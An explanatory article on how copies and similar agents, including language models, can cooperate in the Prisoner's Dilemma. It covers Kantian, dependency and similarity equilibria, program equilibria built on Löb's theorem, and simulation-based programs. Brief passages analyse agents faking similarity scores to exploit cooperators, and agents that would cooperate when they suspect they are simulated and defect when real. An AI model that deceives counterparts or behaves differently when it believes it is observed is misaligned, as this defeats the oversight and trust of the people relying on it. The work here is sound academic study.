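In his 1998 review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore calls Rapoport's argument the "Symmetry Fallacy". He argues elsewhere that two rational players may well make the same choice, but only because each is free to make any move and picks the best one. If defection is rational, both will defect. It doesn't follow that if one did something irrational, the other would too. Schmidt-Petri likewise argues that two players who maximise their payoffs in a symmetric game will naturally behave alike. Matching choices are therefore what one would expect if defecting were rational.

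This is a serious objection to Rapoport's version, in which the players' choices match because both players are rational. It has less force against the version with exact copies, whose choices match because they run the same program, whether or not that program is rational. Binmore answers that players who cannot choose differently from each other are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of the four outcomes are impossible, which leaves a single decision between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 1.

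Binmore also objects to assuming that opponents think as one does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage from the 1980s in which he compares a player who assumes this to a bridge expert who usually loses but blames the others for not playing correctly. He adds that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

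Superrational players cooperate only when they know that the others are superrational too, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It would apply to someone who cooperated with strangers because of Hofstadter's argument, and who would have lost money to the defectors in his experiment. An agent can cooperate with confirmed copies and defect against everyone else, but whether it can confirm that an opponent is a copy depends on what it can see of the opponent's program.

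### Kantian and dependency equilibrium

The economist John Roemer and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn have each proposed a kind of equilibrium that allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, players ask what they would want everyone to do. In a symmetric game, this means choosing the strategy *x* that maximises *u*(*x*, *x*). If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each gets an average of

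2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

which is highest when both always cooperate. Roemer also covers players who differ, such as fishers who work different hours on the same lake. Each fisher asks whether it would be better for them if everyone's hours changed by the same percentage, and the fishers are in equilibrium when none of them wants any such change. In a Nash equilibrium, they overfish because each ignores the cost to the others. Roemer showed that in a standard model of this problem, the Kantian equilibrium is efficient.

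Roemer's players do not need to be copies, because they cooperate by comparing only changes that everyone makes together. His concept describes the outcome when players reason this way, but it doesn't show that a player choosing alone should do so, which defenders of CDT deny.

Spohn's dependency equilibrium (2003) assigns a probability to each pair of moves, so the two players' moves may be correlated. The players are in equilibrium if every move that a player might make has the highest expected payoff, calculated as in EDT, given that the player makes it. Suppose that each player cooperates half the time and that the two moves match three quarters of the time. A player who cooperates then expects ¾ × 2 = 1.5, and a player who defects expects ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5, so this is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also dependency equilibria, each with its own assumptions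 about what a departure from it would indicate. The concept therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it. For exact copies, however, cooperation is the only equilibrium, because it is known in advance that their moves always match.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), Spohn thinks dependency equilibria are both rational and realistic, and defends them with a theory in which the agents' decision processes can be causally linked. Meulemans and colleagues build on this idea in their "embedded equilibrium", where they derive the correlation from how similar the agents actually are instead of assuming it.

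### When the copies see different inputs

If two copies receive different inputs, their shared program determines only a rule for turning inputs into moves. Suppose that one copy reads the number 1 before it plays and the other reads 2, and that the payoffs stay the same. There are now four possible rules without randomness:

| Shared rule | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
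| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate on 1, defect on 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect on 1, cooperate on 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma are numbered 1 and 2. Before a copy reads its number, the rule that gives it the best average result is "always cooperate". Once it has read its number, it would prefer a rule under which it defects and the other copy cooperates. If each copy follows the rule it prefers, both defect. A meaningless label can therefore undo the argument for cooperation. To restore it, the copies can choose their rule as if they had not read their numbers, or each can notice that the other's reasoning mirrors its own. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that it can help if copies do not know which copy they are.

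Other inputs do change the problem. If one copy learns that its client urgently needs the points, the copies no longer face the same decision, and neither has much reason to expect the other to choose as it does.

Another complication is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* notes that two instances with the same weights and prompt share a probability of cooperating but may not make the same move. In that paper's game, a copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each scores −*p* + 2*p* = *p* points on average, so the best shared probability is still 1.

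### When the best plan needs different moves

Superrational players do not always do best by all making the same move. Suppose that a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3. If one copy defected and the other cooperated, they would average 3, which is more than the 2 they get by both cooperating. Like the two taxis, copies with identical inputs can't divide the roles between them, but they can randomise. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each averages

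2*p*² + 6*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 4*p* − 3*p*².

This peaks at about 2.33 when *p* = 2/3, so they should defect a third of the time.

Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" is a more extreme case. A trillionaire tells twenty people, who may not contact one another, that anyone who sends a telegram will win $1 billion, but only if nobody else sends one. If all twenty reason their way to the same move, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends one is about 38 percent, which gives each player a 1.9 percent chance of winning. If they could draw lots together, each would have a 5 percent chance.

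A player whose roll says not to send a telegram has no chance of winning by obeying it, and so seems to have a reason to send one anyway. Hofstadter replies that anyone who would do this never really decided to follow the die. One can also reply by treating the roll as an input to the decision. Everyone with a losing roll faces the same problem, so if one of them can reason their way to sending a telegram, about eighteen others can too, and nobody wins. The original dispute then returns, because a defender of CDT would answer that the other telegrams don't depend on this player's choice, so sending one can only help.

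Hofstadter also ran a real lottery in his column. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. He estimated that 10,000 people had read the rules carefully. Their best shared plan was for each to roll a die with 6,667 faces and enter once if a particular face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. Instead, he received more than 2,000 postcards, 1,133 of them from people asking for a single entry. But 14 people each asked for a googolplex of entries, a number with more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe, and this reduced the prize to practically nothing. The readers were not copies of one another and had no reason to think that everyone else was superrational, and one person who wasn't could ruin the plan.

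### Rationality or modelling?

Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify who is making the decision. If a designer writes one program for both copies, that choice causes both moves, so the designer should make the program cooperate under CDT, EDT and FDT alike if the aim is for the copies to score well. If two owners choose programs separately and the programs know nothing about each other, the owners are in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the disagreement is also about how to model the game, including whether the copies' inputs differ, whether their moves are certain to match, and whether the payoffs already include any concern for the other copy. Binmore's claim that the copies are not really in a Prisoner's Dilemma is largely about modelling.

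The dispute about rationality is over what a single copy should do when it is deciding now, cares only about its own points, cannot affect the other copy and is certain that the two will match. Lewis would say it should defect, and Hofstadter would say it should cooperate, although they agree on what the copies will earn in either case. Hofstadter's supporters point out that pairs who cooperate get 2 each and pairs who defect get 1 each. Lewis's supporters reply that each member of a cooperating pair would have got 3 by defecting. No experiment could settle this, because nobody can observe what a copy would have got by making the other move.

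Supporters of cooperation can add that a CDT agent that knows it is about to be copied would, if it could, first reprogram itself so that the copies cooperate. It would therefore reject in advance the choice it would later consider rational. Meulemans and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed for other cases in which CDT, unlike EDT, leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. A defender of CDT can answer that there is no inconsistency in the copying case, because reprogramming before the copying causes both copies' moves, while a copy that decides afterwards causes only its own.

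## How similar must two agents be for the argument to hold?

The argument for cooperating with an exact copy assumes that the two agents' moves are certain to match, and few real agents meet that condition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that two language-model agents would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Two agents that run the same model for different customers fail this test if the customers give them different prompts. However, models from different companies may behave alike because they learned from overlapping data.

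According to *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), two agents that follow EDT could cooperate without being exact copies if they thought it likely that they would reach the same decision, while agents that follow CDT would not. How likely a match has to be depends on the payoffs and on what the other agent does when it fails to match.

### Two thresholds from one table

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Column makes the same move as Row with probability *p* and the opposite move otherwise. If Row cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* > 3/4.

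Now suppose that Column reasons as Row does with probability *p* and otherwise defects, as standard game theory recommends. Cooperating still earns Row 2*p*. But if Row defects, Column defects in either case, so Row gets 1. The threshold for cooperating therefore falls to 1/2. An agent told only that its opponent is "60 percent similar" should defect on the first reading, because 1.2 is less than 1.8, and cooperate on the second, because 1.2 is more than 1.

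Both thresholds follow from one rule. Cooperating costs Row 1, and Column's cooperation is worth 2 to Row. Under EDT, Row should therefore cooperate if

P(Column cooperates | Row cooperates) − P(Column cooperates | Row defects) > 1/2.

| When Column doesn't match, it | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Difference in probabilities | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 2*p* | 3 − 2*p* | 2*p* − 1 | 3/4 |
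| defects | 2*p* | 1 | *p* | 1/2 |
| tosses a coin | 1 + *p* | 2 − *p* | *p* | 1/2 |

The last row shows why the figures 1/2 and 3/4 don't conflict. If Column has a 1/2 chance of following Row's reasoning and otherwise tosses a coin, their moves have a 3/4 chance of matching.

Both thresholds fall as the other player gains more from cooperation. If cooperating gave the other player 5 instead of 2, and the cooperator still lost 1, the difference in probabilities would only have to exceed 1/5. The thresholds would then be 3/5 for an opponent that otherwise does the opposite and 1/5 for one that otherwise defects.

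A high rate of agreement isn't enough by itself. If two agents each defect in 95 percent of such games, independently of each other, their moves match about 90 percent of the time. But Column is just as likely to cooperate when Row defects as when Row cooperates, so EDT favours defection.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, treated both players as predictable. It is harder to say where the probabilities of correct prediction should come from. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models cooperation among agents that follow evidential decision theory (EDT), but explicitly leaves aside how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other.

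### Similarity equilibrium

In the calculations above, Row has to guess what an unmatched opponent would do. Kundu and colleagues take that behaviour from the equilibrium itself. The players of a symmetric game start from a shared strategy *s*, and one of them considers switching to *s*′. The other player makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps to *s*. With two players, *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s*′,

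*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* *u*(*s*′, *s*′) + (1 − *b*) *u*(*s*′, *s*).

When *b* is 0, the condition becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *s*), which is the condition for a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, it becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *s*′), so *s* must be the best strategy for both players to use, as in Roemer's Kantian equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate. A player who switches to defection expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is below 1/2. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation expects *b* × 2 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 2*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 1/2. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium when *b* is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when *b* is above 1/2, even if players can use mixed strategies. At exactly 1/2, every shared strategy is an equilibrium, including mixed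 ones.

In some other games, moderately similar agents can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who hunts hares always gets 3, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium at every level of similarity, but both hunting hares is also an equilibrium until *b* exceeds 3/5.

With *n* players, each other player *j* joins player *i*'s switch independently with probability *bᵢⱼ*. Kundu and colleagues proved that in any similarity equilibrium *s*, and for any alternative *s*′,

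*uᵢ*(*s*, …, *s*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*′, …, *s*′) − *Rᵢ*(1 − ∏ *bᵢⱼ*),

where *Rᵢ* is the gap between player *i*'s best and worst payoffs in the game, and the product runs over all the other players. The product is the chance that everyone joins the switch, in which case player *i* gets *uᵢ*(*s*′, …, *s*′). If anyone fails to join, player *i* falls short of that by at most *Rᵢ*. Adding up the players' bounds gives a bound on total welfare.

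The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. If every *b* is 0.9, two players fall short of the best shared outcome by at most 10 percent of the payoff range, but ten players can fall short by as much as 61 percent. These are worst cases, and players can do much better in particular games. In one such game, each player can put one unit into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. Full contribution is the only equilibrium once *b* exceeds 1/2 with three players, or about 0.63 with ten.

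When *b* is between 0 and 1, a similarity equilibrium may not exist. Kundu and colleagues show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When *b* is 0.45 and both charge 5, a seller who cuts to 4 expects 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 5.1, which is more than the 5 from staying. Cutting from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 is also profitable. But if both charge 2, a seller who goes back to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 0 = 2.25, which is more than 2, and the cuts can start again. Randomising doesn't help, because a seller gains by switching from any mixture of prices to some single price. No equilibrium exists for *b* between 0.4 and 0.5.

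Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly to describe how language models reason when told how similar they are to an opponent. They don't claim to settle whether an ideal agent should reason this way, and defenders of CDT would say it shouldn't.

### Agents that see how different they are

One can avoid that dispute by moving the choice from the agents to their designers. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) does this with a "difference meta-game". Two designers each submit a policy to play a game for them. Each policy receives a single, possibly inaccurate number for how different the two policies are, and turns that number into a move. A designer who submits a less cooperative policy changes the number, and through it the other policy's move. The designers are therefore playing an ordinary game with ordinary Nash equilibria, which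 even a follower of CDT can accept.

Suppose each designer chooses only a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error, which differs for each agent and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

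If Row's designer lowers the threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1. Row's agent then defects when its error exceeds 0.8, which happens 20 percent of the time, and Column's defects when its error exceeds 0.9, which happens 10 percent of the time. Row gains 0.2 × 1 from its own defections and loses 0.1 × 2 from Column's, so the change has no net effect on its payoff. Other changes are no better, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If Column's cooperation were worth 3 to Row instead of 2, Row would lose by lowering its threshold. Larger errors don't prevent full cooperation in this example as long as they have an upper limit, because the designers can raise their thresholds in proportion. With no upper limit, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

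In their main theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some measure of difference can support an outcome exactly when the outcome gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1. A measure with only two values, 0 and 1, is enough. It is 0 only when both designers have submitted the intended policies. Each policy plays its part in the desired outcome if the measure is 0 and punishes the opponent if it is 1. Agents that see only this number can therefore sustain every outcome that they could sustain by reading each other's entire code.

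This range includes lopsided outcomes. With a suitable similarity measure, one agent can cooperate all the time while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, giving them payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. Such a measure is odd, since it rates two different policies as more alike than two copies of the same policy. A second theorem covers measures that rate copies as most similar, treat both players alike, and reveal little about policies that are very different. In symmetric games where each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium under such a measure gives both players the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents then cooperate equally often. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the designers still have to find the better one.

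### Can agents learn it?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each move was a mathematical function with ten inputs and three outputs. One function counted as full cooperation and another as full defection, and other moves were more or less cooperative depending on their distance from these two. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. Each received a noisy measure of its difference from the other, and the two took turns adjusting to score better against each other.

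In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A policy of cooperating only with similar opponents is better than defecting if the opponent already has such a policy, but worse otherwise, so neither network would have gained by adopting it first.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as it grew. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still partly cooperated. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to the payoff for full cooperation than to the payoff for mutual defection.

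Pretraining gave the networks roughly the policy that the theory calls for, so the experiment shows that such cooperation can partly survive further selfish training, but not that selfish training would discover it. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then quickly lost much of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried a method in which each network takes into account how its opponent will learn. This sometimes produced cooperation without pretraining, but the result could change with the random seed.

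### Who measures similarity, and on what?

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants the agents to cooperate could provide the number measuring their similarity, or that the agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. Ideal Bayesian agents might also infer their similarity from experience.

Kundu and colleagues tried to measure how similar language models are. They gave five models questions from four tests, covering personality, moral dilemmas, expert knowledge and problems like Newcomb's, and counted how often each pair gave the same answer. They also had models estimate their similarity to another model after reading its answers and reasoning. The scores fell between 62 and 99 percent, except for answer-matching on the expert questions, where agreement was lower. The models' own estimates depended more on which model was judging than on the test,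 and they were lower when the judge saw only the answers.

These percentages are not the *b* of the similarity equilibrium. Two agents that answered the two-option moral questions at random would agree about half the time. Some of those questions also have an obvious answer, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake, so agreement on them isn't evidence that two agents would reason alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Kundu and colleagues argue, a score justifies cooperation only to the extent that it is evidence of how the other agent will act in the game. Some of the models they tested cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses. People may make a similar mistake, since an experiment cited in the paper found that people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

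If an agent cooperates whenever the reported similarity is high, an opponent that can fake the report can easily exploit the agent by defecting. The opponent then gets a payoff of 3 and the agent gets 0. The opponent might tamper with the report, or give cooperative answers on the test and then defect in the game.

Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a variant in which each player tries to make the other see a difference of zero between them, and sometimes succeeds. Suppose that both agents would otherwise always cooperate, and that a defector's faking works with probability *m*. The defector gains 1 either way, but loses the other agent's cooperation, worth 2, if the faking fails. Defecting is better on average if 1 > 2(1 − *m*), so cooperation breaks down once faking works more than half the time.

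A shared label is an even weaker basis for cooperation if agents can display any label they like, whatever their policy. Every Nash equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is then mutual defection, because a defector can display the cooperators' label. In simulations of evolving populations, labels sometimes sustain cooperation, but only because new cooperative labels keep replacing old ones. A group of cooperators with a shared label prospers until a defector with the same label appears and takes over, and by then another cooperative label may have emerged.

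## What changes when agents can read or simulate each other's code?

A false label can deceive because it is separate from the agent's policy. Agents have less room to deceive each other if they reveal the programs that will choose their moves. In a program game, two people each submit a program that receives the other's source code as input and then chooses a move. As with similarity scores, changing one program can change the other's move, so even people who follow causal decision theory can have a reason to submit a cooperative program.

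### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Howard did so again in 1988. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz built a general theory on the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

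Suppose two people submit CliqueBot in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. Both programs cooperate, and each person gets 2. If one person submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

Tennenholtz used the same device to prove a folk theorem. In the version given in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1. For example, the players could agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will cooperate half the time, which gives Row 1 and Column 2.5.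 Each program follows the agreement if the other's code is exactly as agreed, and defects otherwise. Row gains nothing by submitting a different program, because Column's would then defect and Row would get at most 1.

These equilibria break easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of two programmers. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", and their programs defect against each other. Programmers working separately would have to write identical code, down to the spaces, and a list of acceptable programs helps only with those its author thought of.

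### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does and ignores how the code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

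FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent with that rule. The answer follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself.

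Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Write □*A* for "*A* has a proof". The programmer Vladimir Slepnev first proved that the two cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues give the argument in five lines, each of which Peano arithmetic can prove:

1. □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A*. This is how the programs work: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
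2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof that both cooperate is also a proof that each does.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. Line 4 is the condition that Löb's theorem requires, with "*A* and *B*" as the statement.

Since the proof exists, each FairBot finds it and cooperates. The argument doesn't depend on the two having the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. A parallel argument for mutual defection fails at line 1 because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

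Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let *C* be any statement for which the system can prove □*C* → *C*. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then *C*". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of *C*, and *C* is then true because □*C* → *C*. So if Ψ has a proof, *C* is true. This conclusion is Ψ itself, which the system has now proved without assuming anything about Ψ, so *C* follows.

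FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

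The second test needs stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires ruling out that Peano arithmetic proves a falsehood, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds that consistency as an axiom for this test.

### Provers with limited time

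FairBot as described cannot be written as a program, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The mathematician Andrew Critch limited its search to proofs of up to *k* characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for this limited search. If *k* is large enough, the limited FairBots still cooperate with each other.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do against each other. About 95 percent guessed that the proof searches would run out and both would defect. The most common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to contain another proof, which would contain another, and so on without end. The self-referring sentence in Löb's proof avoids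 this regress.

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", swaps the roles of cooperation and defection in DUPOC. It defects only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Yet two CUPODs both defect when *k* is large. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that there is such a proof. When *k* is small, CUPOD can fail to detect even obvious defection. If *k* is 10, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters.

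Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, and checked the proof by computer. They use a proof system in which the symbols for the two moves are interchangeable, so swapping them in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, they must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, and CUPOD, the more generous-looking program, gets 0.

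Other pairings remain unsolved, and Critch and colleagues also left open whether a limited PrudentBot is possible. The difficulty is that a search can fail to find a short proof without there being a short proof that it fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that runs a search to check whether its opponent is CUPOD, and cooperates with everyone else. This program cooperates with DUPOC, but to prove that, DUPOC has to prove that the program's search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within DUPOC's limit. DUPOC cooperates if it fits and defects otherwise.

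### Running the opponent's program

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and makes the same move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

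When two of these programs meet, every run has probability ε of ending the chain. The number of simulations *N* that one program sets off therefore follows a geometric distribution:

P(*N* = *n*) = (1 − ε)*ⁿ* ε, with an average of (1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.1, the chain is 9 simulations deep on average, and the chance that it reaches 50 or more is about 0.5 percent. It ends with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates, the run that simulated it copies that move, and so on outwards, so both programs always cooperate.

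A smaller ε means longer chains, but a large ε makes exploitation profitable. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε, which is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

The table compares the programs so far, with *k* large enough for the searches to succeed. A reworded copy has different code but does the same thing as the original.

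| Program | Own copy | Reworded copy | Unconditional cooperator | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot, DUPOC | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| CUPOD | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects with probability 1 − ε |

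Two people who want robust cooperation might choose different methods, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that their programs can still cooperate. FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, again by Löb's theorem. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the ε-grounded program copies FairBot, so if its cooperation were provable, it would be true. PrudentBot is also compatible with these programs if it accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε instead of always, but CliqueBot is not.

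Simulation is harder with three players. If each run simulates both of the other programs with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. That is 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so the number of runs tends to grow without limit. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number of runs but can leave a program unable to determine whom to punish. If the simulation shows the second player defecting, that player may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing the third.

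Cooper and colleagues let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program gives the programs it simulates a shortened sequence, so the process halts, and a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated. With shared randomness, simulation can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. They also proved that without it, no simulation-based program can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

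### When simulation costs something

The discussion so far has assumed that both players can simulate each other without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and gives up some payoff to do so. It finds that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, simulation allows equilibria that are better for both.

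Suppose a client can give an agent a job or walk away. If the client walks away, both get 0. If the client hands over the job, an honest agent earns 1 for each of them, while a cheating agent gets 2 and the client loses 1. Without simulation, the agent would cheat, so the client walks away. Now suppose the client can first simulate the agent to learn what it will do, which reduces the client's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the agent cheats 10 percent of the time, and the client runs the simulation half the time and otherwise hands over the job unchecked. The client then averages 0.8 and the agent 1.

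In this example the rate of cheating equals the price of a simulation, so cheaper simulation makes the agent more honest. Some cheating remains at any price above zero, because a client who was sure of the agent's honesty would not pay to check. There is also still an equilibrium in which the agent always cheats and the client always walks away.

Simulation can also make both players worse off, as Kovarik and colleagues proved. For example, suppose a client and an agent can play a guessing game, but the agent may decline, in which case both get 0. If the agent plays, it secretly chooses heads or tails and the client guesses which. After a right guess, the client gains 3 and the agent loses 1. After a wrong guess, these payoffs are swapped. If both choose at random, each averages 1. If the client can give up 0.1 to run a simulation that reveals the agent's choice, the agent declines 95 percent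 of the time in equilibrium. The client's average falls to 0.05 and the agent's to 0, because the agent needs its choice to be unpredictable and a client that can run an exact copy of it can predict that choice.

### Not knowing which copy is real

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, by the same three researchers, both agents watch a simulation of the game they are about to play. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation is run. Before choosing, each agent sees the results of all the simulations nested below its own level, but it doesn't know whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that other agents are watching.

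Suppose each level has probability δ of being a simulation that someone is watching and probability 1 − δ of being real. Every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection, in which case it defects. If an agent that has seen only cooperation defects and is real, it gets 3 instead of 2. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect, and the real outcome will pay 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore changes its expected payoff by (1 − δ) − δ, which is not a gain if δ is at least 1/2.

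This is the same threshold as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where δ was the probability of another round. Kovarik and colleagues proved more generally that a game with recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the same game. A single encounter can therefore support any cooperation that a long relationship could, along with every bad equilibrium of that relationship. These results depend on the agents being unable to tell whether they are in a simulation, because agents that could tell would cooperate inside it and defect outside.

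### Language models that write and read strategies

People have found it hard to write programs that can interpret an arbitrary opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and moved at random. Language models may do better because they can read code without proving anything about it or running it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of the other player's program.

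Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent correct. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini still got 84.2 percent right, so it was mostly following the program's logic. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, but an error rate of one in eight would matter to an agent that risks getting 0.

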